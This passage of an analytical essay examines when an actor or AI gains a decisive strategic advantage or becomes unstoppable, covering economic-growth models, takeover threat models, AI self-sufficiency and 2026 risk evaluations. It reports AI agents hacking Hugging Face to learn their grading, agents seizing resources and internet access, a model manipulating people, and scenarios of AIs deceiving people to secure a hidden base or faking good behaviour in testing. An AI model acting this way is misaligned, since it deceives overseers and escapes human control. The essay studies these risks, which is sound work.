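Suppose project X has hoarded 100 ideas and project Y has hoarded 10, so X is 90 ahead. If Y gains 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If research everywhere then speeds up tenfold, Y gains 300 ideas a year and can cover those 90 ideas in less than four months. X would need a lead of 900 ideas to stay three years ahead.

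Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car reaches each point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if every project hoards everything it discovers, the lead in ideas grows while the lead in time stays the same.

In reality, most of what a project uses comes from public research. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from work that anyone can use. This is like a strong wind that provides 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second car just as hard. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much shorter. In the example above, if X's lead grew from 90 ideas to 120 while Y's yearly gain rose from 30 to 300, X's lead in time would fall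 from three years to less than five months.

Faster progress shrinks the leader's lead and the lead that a DSA requires by the same factor, so the leader gets no closer to a DSA. If progress becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead shrinks to 0.3 years, which still represents three years of industrial progress at the old speed. A DSA requires thirty years of progress at that speed, so the leader has to increase its advantage tenfold during the takeoff. Kokotajlo judged this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

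Part of the original argument still holds. If leaks and spying remain slow while research accelerates, hoarding becomes easier than it was in earlier periods of rapid growth. Kokotajlo agreed with a reader who made this point, but he was unsure whether the effect would offset the shrinking lead. How much research happens in one place also matters. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a DSA. Such a company would depend more on its own research and less on progress made elsewhere.

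Christiano disagreed less than Kokotajlo had expected. He thought it plausible that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. But he doubted that a smaller body such as a company could do it. Kokotajlo answered that a company might not have to fight its government if it could gain control of that government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods.

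Another reader of the review suggested measuring the required advantage in economic terms. An AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably conquer the rest by military force, without any unproven persuasion technology. The reader offered this as an upper limit, since subtler methods might require a much smaller share.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he describes as speculative, examines whether a country could get that far ahead through economic growth alone. If it could, it might gain a DSA without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

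Under ordinary exponential growth, a country cannot increase its relative lead just by having a larger economy. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will stay eight times the size. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output for building still more. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

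He illustrates the idea with hyperbolic growth, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If *Y* is output and *k* is a constant, the growth rate is *kY*, so output increases by *kY*² per year. Starting from an output of *Y*₀, this gives

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

If two countries that do not trade or share technology start with outputs of 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.001 per year, the larger initially grows at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%.

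| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the divergence comes at the end. The larger country gains only nine percentage points in the first ten years. By year 15 its output doubles every 14 months, and by year 16.5 it doubles about every six weeks. Shortly afterwards the equation gives infinite output, so no real economy could follow it to that point. The argument therefore depends on how fast an economy can grow before it reaches physical limits. Davidson thinks both AI labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double within weeks.

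Trade among rivals raises the share of world output that a country must start with to outgrow them. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 40 and three rivals start with 20 each. If nobody trades, the leader reaches 100 after 15 years and each rival reaches about 29, so the leader's share rises from 40% to 54%. If the three rivals trade freely and grow as one economy of 60, their combined output reaches 600 in that time, and the leader's share falls to 14%. Davidson concludes that a country must start with more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else.

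The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson considers it quite plausible that a lead in AI would raise that share above half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. He says a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. That figure is roughly right if the factor of eight applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from one third to eight thirds, for a share of 73%. The factor can't apply to the share itself, because eight times a quarter is more than the whole. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so as a trading bloc they would not need such a rise.

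No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips are the clearest example. Davidson argues that a leader with more than half of world output could still keep its lead. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader's share would be unchanged, and its output would soon recover if its economy was doubling every few months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

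A bloc that outgrew everyone else would face the same problem as Bostrom's conspirators, since a majority of its members could later outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would have a government to prevent such a split.

### Would rivals copy the leader's technology?

Davidson is least sure about the spread of technology. Copying is easier than inventing, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century. A leading country could try to guard its discoveries, but its companies would want to sell their products abroad, where buyers could take them apart. They would also have good reason to build abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more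 robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks and spying happen at human speed, and he later made a similar reply to Davidson. If the leader advances a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere will still need about as long as before to reverse-engineer a new product, so it will be obsolete by the time they succeed. Spies would also have less to steal, because AI systems rather than people would be doing the secret work.

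Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, and that if it were nearly as good as the leader's, it would speed up copying as much as the leader's AI sped up invention. He accepted that if rivals were six months behind during an explosive burst of AI progress, reverse engineering might well be too slow. But he expected the burst to end and rivals to get similar AI soon afterwards. Rivals would then have time to catch up, unless the leader already owned most of the world's useful machinery. Kokotajlo expected factories and robots to multiply fast enough for the leader to own that much before rivals got similar AI, while Davidson was more doubtful.

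This exchange does not undo the 2021 retraction. Slow copying by rivals helps a leader that makes most of its discoveries in private, but it helps much less if the leader gets nine tenths of its ideas from public research, which rivals can also read.

Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before it lost that monopoly. He put the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimated that the doubling time just after AGI would be closer to a year, so overtaking the world would take almost nine years. He thought a company was unlikely to succeed, but later judged it more plausible because the AI available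 after a burst of software progress would be much stronger than the first AGI.

A country could also make an economic lead permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, it would keep that share even after others caught up with its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything.

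Even an actor with an overwhelming share of world output would not necessarily have a decisive strategic advantage, because a much poorer state with nuclear weapons could still deter an attack.

### Decisive economic advantage

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) studied when an early lead in AGI grows and when it fades. He says a country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself, so that the income gap widens and the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter. This advantage does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone, and Sytsma leaves open how economic dominance would turn into political or military dominance.

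His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware and, in some cases, other capital they have. A gap in one of these can widen the others. Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, and better AI encourages wider use. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows even wider use.

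Without limits on hardware, and once the initial head start is over, the core of the model is a pair of equations. Here *x* is the gap in quality and *z* is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale:

d*x*/d*t* = λ*ₓx* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ*_z z*

The λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow on its own, and they are negative if the gap fades as the follower imitates the leader. β is how strongly wider use improves quality, and ρ is how strongly better quality leads to wider use. Even when both λ terms are negative, the gaps grow if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. If each gap would fade at 20% a year on its own, λₓλ_z is 0.04. The follower then catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, because βρ is 0.01, but the leader pulls away if both are 0.3, because βρ is 0.09.

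If λ*ₓ* is positive, the leader's AI helps improve itself fast enough to widen the gap in quality, even without improvements that come from its use. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion.

Neither condition includes the size of the initial lead. In this model, a lead of any size eventually becomes large if the feedback is strong enough and fades otherwise, so the model has no threshold comparable to Kokotajlo's thirty years or Davidson's half of world output.

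Because nobody knows the true strength of these effects, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each, drawing most of the values at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let capital adjust to new technology either quickly or slowly. Across all the runs:

- In about 21%, the system tended back towards balance.
- In about 28%, the gap tended to grow but had not reached a hundredfold difference in income by year 20. The leader's income was on average only about 30% higher.
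- In about 51%, the leader had at least a hundred times the follower's income by year 20.

For blocs of equal population, a hundredfold gap would give the leader 99% of their combined income. Longer head starts made such a gap more common. With quick capital adjustment, it occurred in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one. The share of runs that tended towards balance stayed near 20% throughout, so a longer head start made divergence more extreme but not more frequent.

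An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the loop between use and quality drove only two. Runs with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others generally took longer.

The 51% depends on the range of λ*ₓ* values Sytsma chose, so it is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. He drew λ*ₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in about five runs out of eight. An intelligence explosion was therefore built into roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. More than three quarters of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. The figure would have been much lower if the range had included fewer positive values. He based the upper end of the range on estimates that automating AI research could make software progress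 three to six times faster. He then assumed that half of this progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. He describes these as simplifying assumptions.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. The stronger of his two strategies restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. At full strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the runs with an intelligence explosion, but in 93% of those without one. The second group had only about eighty runs, so the exact percentage means little, but the difference is large. Restrictions on hardware can stop a leader whose advantage comes from building and using hardware, but they do much less once AI is improving itself.

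The model leaves out alliances and explicit trade in goods, which Davidson found could decide the result. It also assumes that AGI does what its operators want and stays under human oversight, so the simulations apply only to people using obedient AI to dominate others.

### Measured leads in late 2026

No one has measured a project's lead over all its rivals combined. The closest evidence concerns the gap between closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a broad index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon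 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap in chips is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to stay about four years behind the American company Nvidia until 2030.

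Kokotajlo's rule can convert these gaps into the speed of progress at which each would be worth thirty industrial years.

| Gap | Length | Speed needed, compared with the industrial era |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models | 93 days | 118 times |
| Best open-weight models behind closed models, average for 2026 | 4 months | 90 times |
| Chinese laboratories behind American ones | 6 to 9 months | 40 to 60 times |
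| Huawei behind Nvidia in chips | 4 years | 7.5 times |

Under the original 2019 argument, most of these leads would be long enough for a DSA somewhere within Christiano's range of 10 to 100 times. Under the corrected argument, they would be long enough only if the leader could keep them from shrinking as progress accelerated. The table also overstates the leader's advantage. A closed laboratory's nearest rival is probably another closed laboratory, which may be only weeks behind, and a four-year lead in chips does not imply an equal lead in everything else an army or economy needs.

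Comparing public models can also make a lead look smaller than it is. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader keeps its models private for six months and its rival releases immediately, a true lead of nine months appears as three. The error would be worst in the scenario Kokotajlo described, where leading companies stop publishing. If Anthropic had never released Fable 5.1 or anything stronger, Kimi K3.1 Pro might have seemed level with the best closed models, even though the real gap would have been the same. Followers can hold back models too, which can make the lead look larger than it is.

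The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests.

Computing power may be a better guide to future leads than benchmark scores. Somala and Bye estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million, and that Huawei's flagship chip had about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's. On those figures, Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

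The compute gap is also visible in individual data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimated that its computing power equalled that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expected the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

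The ratio is smaller for the two countries as a whole. Freedom Frequency puts US computing capacity at about seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. Parrack considers this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, and put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. The same kinds of feedback widen the gaps in Sytsma's model.

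But a national lead belongs to a single actor only if the country can act as one. Suppose the United States had nine times as much computing power as China, divided equally among five companies, while China pooled all of its own. Each American company would have 1.8 times as much as China, but only 18 percent of the two countries' total, and the other four companies would be among its rivals.

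## When would AI be beyond the combined power of humanity to stop?

However far an actor is ahead of its rivals, its AI is prepotent only if all of humanity acting together could not stop it. No AI had reached this level by late 2026, mainly because AI still runs on chips, electricity and machinery that people make and repair. Forecasts of how long this dependence will last range from less than ten years to forever.

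### Three routes to prepotence

Critch and Krueger argue that technological autonomy, fast replication and social acumen might each make an AI prepotent. They think prepotent AI is probably physically possible, since they see no reason to expect that evolution made humans as good as possible at controlling their environment.

Technological autonomy here means the ability to do original science and engineering better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. An AI with this ability might build other systems that are prepotent, or expand its own industry until humans could resist it no better than wild animals can resist the spread of human industry.

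If such an AI relied at first on human laboratories, mines and factories, people acting together could close them and stop its designs from being built. This would no longer work once the AI had its own factories and could build or defend them faster than people could destroy them. People could not count on inventing a countermeasure at that point, because the AI would be better at inventing than they were.

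An AI could also become unstoppable by copying itself and consuming the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot interfere before it is complete.

Whether people could stop a replicating AI would depend on how early they acted. Suppose its machines double in number every month and people can destroy 1,000 a month. If people start when there are 750 machines, the number grows to 1,500 and people destroy 1,000. The remaining 500 double to 1,000 the next month, and people destroy them all. If people start when there are 1,500, they never catch up, because the number left after each month rises to 2,000, then 3,000, then 5,000.

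In this example the critical number is 1,000, and a population starting from one machine would reach it in about ten months. If the machines doubled every week, people would have only a week to deal with each new generation, so the critical number would fall to about 230. The AI would reach it in eight weeks.

Copying software is much easier than copying machines. A program can spread quickly across existing computers, but people could turn those computers off. To be unstoppable through replication alone, an AI would have to reproduce its hardware and power supply too, or be so well hidden or defended that nobody could shut it down.

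Social acumen is the ability to manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger illustrate the power of persuasion with the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's influence through language during political unrest.

Manipulation fits the definition of prepotence less easily than invention or replication does. Under the unanimity condition, everyone suddenly agrees to stop the AI, which would undo much of what it had achieved by persuasion. An AI that governs only because people trust it is therefore not prepotent. It becomes prepotent if it uses their trust to get something they cannot take back, such as an army of machines that obeys only the AI. It might also have misled people about where its servers were, and they would still not know where to look after agreeing to stop it.

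### Could AIs no smarter than people defeat everyone?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs might not need any superhuman ability to overpower humanity, because there could be so many of them. By "defeat" he meant that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumed that AIs with roughly human skills worked together against humans, and set aside why they would want to.

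His argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. The developer of the first human-level AI could therefore use its training hardware to run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. The training hardware could then supply 10¹⁶ seconds of work, enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves.

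The result is only as reliable as the two assumptions, which he based on a forecasting report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would be 30 million. That would still be more than ten times the size of the US armed forces, but equal to a much smaller fraction of the human population.

Karnofsky expected the number of copies to grow after that. Each copy could do any job a person can do remotely from a computer, and might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. There might soon be billions of them, with an economy as large as the human one. He compared them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

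Karnofsky accepted that people could make things harder for the AIs by trying to switch them off. If most of the AIs' servers were in a few places, people who noticed the danger could attack those places or cut their power. The AIs would need what he called a "headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. He thought they could get one by persuading, deceiving or threatening people into helping them, or by hiding their work on a company's own computers. If they already operated many weapons, they might be able to defend a piece of territory openly. Once a headquarters was dangerous enough, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today.

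Karnofsky's scenario depends largely on people who help the AIs or are afraid to fight them. Under the unanimity condition, these people would join everyone else in supporting an attack. The AIs could therefore defeat a divided humanity before they became prepotent. They would become prepotent only once their headquarters could survive an attack by all of humanity.

Keeping the number of AIs small might not be enough to prevent this. If people used only a tiny part of the world's computing power for human-level AI, any AI that escaped would find plenty of hardware to run copies of itself. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

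Karnofsky also doubted that a balance of power would protect people if many companies and governments had AI. If the AIs were all willing to cooperate against humans, the danger would depend on their total numbers and resources, regardless of who owned them. His argument depends heavily on this cooperation, because if a large share of the AIs stayed loyal to their owners, they would strengthen the human side.

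### Could AI keep going without people?

Even hundreds of millions of AIs that could do any remote job would need someone to repair power lines and make new chips. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a population of AIs as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to maintain their power supply, chips and buildings. They could run some extra copies of themselves by writing more efficient code, but would eventually need more hardware. That would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips, and building new data centres and power plants. In the longer run, they would have to find new raw materials when old ones ran out, and adapt to heating or pollution from their own industry.

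AIs that could do all this would not count as self-sufficient until they were doing it. If people still built and repaired the power plants, for example, and those people died, the grid might fail before the AIs could build enough robots. Cotra did not expect a long delay between AIs being able to do this work and doing it, because companies in the chip and AI industries would have strong reasons to automate. She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

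Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, is much more sceptical. In their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra thinks poor control software is the main reason they are not very useful. If so, progress in AI could make them useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Robot hands lack the touch and precision of human hands. Robots also use too much energy and break down too often, while a human body can work for decades and heal from cuts.

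Lee also expects robots to spread slowly even once they work. Six years earlier, he had visited the delivery robot company Starship, when its robots seemed ready to appear on every pavement. The company had grown a great deal since, but its robots were still not everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired humanoid robots.

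Arithmetic gives a similar answer. If production starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles every year, the total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year. If production triples every year, the total does so early in the tenth. Both figures assume the robots never wear out. If production doubled every year but each robot lasted only a week, 100 million would not be working at once until the twentieth year. Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore requires very fast growth in production, far fewer robots, or some other technology.

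Lee also considers the possibility that highly intelligent AIs might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, which could make humanoid robots unnecessary. She accepts that clever enough AI would probably find some solution, but thinks a completely new approach might take decades to develop.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Workers know which settings each machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such tasks because automating them is profitable, and that sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

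The number of people AIs need matters long before it falls to zero. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. If AIs needed only a few thousand, they might be able to coerce or recruit enough of them. Lee doubts the number will fall that far before AIs are fully self-sufficient, because the work is spread out. Even if machines did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there for the remaining 1%. But he agrees that AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them.

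This dependence gives humanity a simple way to stop AI. If everyone whose work sustains the AIs stopped working at the same time, the AIs would eventually fail. People would suffer too, because they rely on many of the same power stations, but prepotence depends on whether they could stop the AI, however much they suffered. The main weakness of a strike is that it takes time, so an AI with stored fuel and spare parts could do irreversible damage before it shut down.

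Being self-sufficient is therefore not quite the same as being prepotent. An AI that still depended on people could wreck civilisation, even if doing so destroyed the AI too. A self-sufficient AI population, on the other hand, might be easy to stop, for example if it obeyed its owners or occupied a few sites that armies could bomb. Cotra describes a much later stage, when people would be worse than useless for any physical task and every country would rely on a fully automated military. She thinks AI could then take over trivially if it wanted to. People would probably be unable to stop the AI by then unless it agreed to stop.

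A takeover could also happen before AIs are self-sufficient. Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could control the world while still needing people for important physical work. In that case, people could stop them by refusing to work, but each worker might be too frightened to refuse alone.

RAND researchers studied the harder task of killing every human. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, argued in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that this would not be easy. According to The Sociable, RAND found that an AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, gain access to key physical systems, keep running without humans to maintain it, and be able to persuade people. Even after a pandemic, it would have to find and kill isolated groups of survivors.

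Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI would not need to act quickly once people had lost control, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. Scattered survivors might have no means of stopping it. RAND's doubts about extinction are therefore weaker evidence against prepotence than against extinction, since an AI could become unstoppable long before it could kill everyone.

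### Is prepotence itself a harm?

A prepotent AI would not necessarily harm anyone. The main reason to expect harm is Critch and Krueger's human fragility argument that most large changes to the Earth would leave it unfit for people unless someone took care to prevent this.

The argument holds even if each particular disaster is unlikely. If people have ten basic physical needs, and a transformation of the planet has an independent 10% chance of violating each one, the chance that it violates at least one is about 65%. Small changes can also add up over time. For example, if an AI economy warmed the planet slightly each decade, machines might keep adapting long after people no longer could.

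Humanity has already transformed the Earth and survived, so a large transformation need not be fatal when those responsible for it care about human survival. People could change course, and they had a reason to limit the damage because they had to live with the results. But machines that did not need food or clean air would have no such reason unless someone had given them one.

An aligned prepotent AI could keep the air breathable, grow food and prevent wars while being too powerful for anyone to stop. Critch and Krueger suggest that a deep commitment by the whole AI research community might be enough for people to eventually hand over control of the Earth and survive.

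Research on human organisations gives mixed evidence on whether a prepotent AI could stay safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts closely affect one another, and AI might turn the whole world into such a system. Other researchers found that well-managed organisations can run hazardous systems for decades without an incident. That is encouraging, but a prepotent AI would have to stay safe indefinitely, and people would have no way to step in if it went wrong.

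Critch and Krueger ask why not build "highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead". An AI that people could stop might cure the same diseases and grow the same food. A defender of prepotent AI could answer that only an unstoppable system could reliably prevent war or block the creation of a worse AI. But if no one could stop the system, any mistake in its design would also be permanent, so this answer is convincing only if people can be very sure the design is right.

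Karnofsky also considers the argument that it might be fine for AIs to replace human rule because they may have rights too. He would welcome a compromise that respected such rights. But he expects that AIs able to defeat everyone would by default run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have, which might give no weight to beauty or to preventing suffering.

On this evidence, prepotence is a condition for catastrophe rather than a catastrophe itself, because the outcome depends on what the AI does. Even if the AI is kind, prepotence is a serious loss for anyone who thinks people should be able to govern themselves. If the AI turned out to be less kind than people had thought, they could no longer do anything about it.

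### How close are the systems of 2026?

The best evidence on technological autonomy comes from tests of AI systems on research and software tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI for dangerous capabilities, reported testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could do. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success.

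METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to measure the upper limit of its abilities. Technological autonomy in Critch and Krueger's sense would require far more than automating such projects, since the AI would have to outperform the world's best experts combined, including in industry.

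Progress has been fast since then. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the abilities most useful for AI research were getting harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but added that they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that risk.

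METR reached a similar judgement about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had missed. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or on alignment training, and thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not an independent test of the models. If they are right,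 much of the current safety margin will disappear as models improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve too.

Several incidents in 2026 involved early forms of replication and manipulation. Hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that coordinated to gain resources and internet access, and mentions a similar incident in which an Anthropic model manipulated people. Yudkowsky and Soares, prominent advocates of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, see the incidents as signs of worse to come.

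Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, draw a more reassuring conclusion. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Known security methods would also have prevented the Hugging Face attack. However, they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve in areas such as hacking, and they think controlling more capable agents will require much more investment.

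Unreliability is another obstacle to a takeover. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what AI agents can do and what they can do reliably protects people from a sudden takeover, at least for now. An AI with a 99% chance of completing each step of a 100-step plan would complete the whole plan only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time, so a fairly small improvement in reliability could remove most of this protection.

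*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Such an AI would do enormous damage, and people would find it hard to organise a response without the internet. But it would not be prepotent if people could still stop it by turning off the computers and power stations it needed.

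Humanity as a whole can still stop AI as long as AI needs the work of tens of millions of people. This dependence will probably change more slowly than AI's capabilities, because ending it would require mines, chip factories and power plants that run without people. It is also easier to observe. Estimates of what AI can do may be out of date within months, and Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to seize control.

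## Which threshold matters for takeover by misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI would need a decisive strategic advantage to be sure of taking over the world, and once it was prepotent, people could no longer undo what it had done. But an AI could be dangerous before it reached either threshold. It could kill millions of people, and it might attempt a takeover with little chance of success if it expected its chances to get worse.

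### Why each threshold matters

A DSA is relevant because a misaligned AI may be an opponent, and an AI with a DSA over humanity would win. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to contain but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work around efforts to stop it. It might also behave well during testing because it expected to have more influence after its release.

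Prepotence is relevant because an AI could ruin the world without wanting to govern it. A reader of Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), suggested an example in which AIs lobby politicians to legalise heat pollution, then build factories that copy themselves across the ocean floor until the oceans boil. The AIs break no laws and have no interest in governing anyone. People would miss this danger if they looked only for AIs that planned to seize power, but they would find it if they asked whether anyone could still stop the factories.

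The case for the DSA threshold also depends on a claim about what AIs will want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that most agents would therefore pursue it no matter what it required. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that takeover is likely would have to show that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show this.

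The incidents of 2026 fit his distinction. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how they were being graded, a much narrower goal than taking over.

Some of Thorstad's other evidence is weaker. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the objection, but it doesn't show how a much more powerful system would act. A deceptive AI would also know which answer people wanted to hear.

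### Catastrophe without victory

Kaj Sotala proposed a lower threshold, which he calls a major strategic advantage (MSA). *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) defines an MSA as advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious damage to human well-being around the world and at least ten million deaths. The full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), argues that it may be unwise to consider only AIs that could dominate the world.

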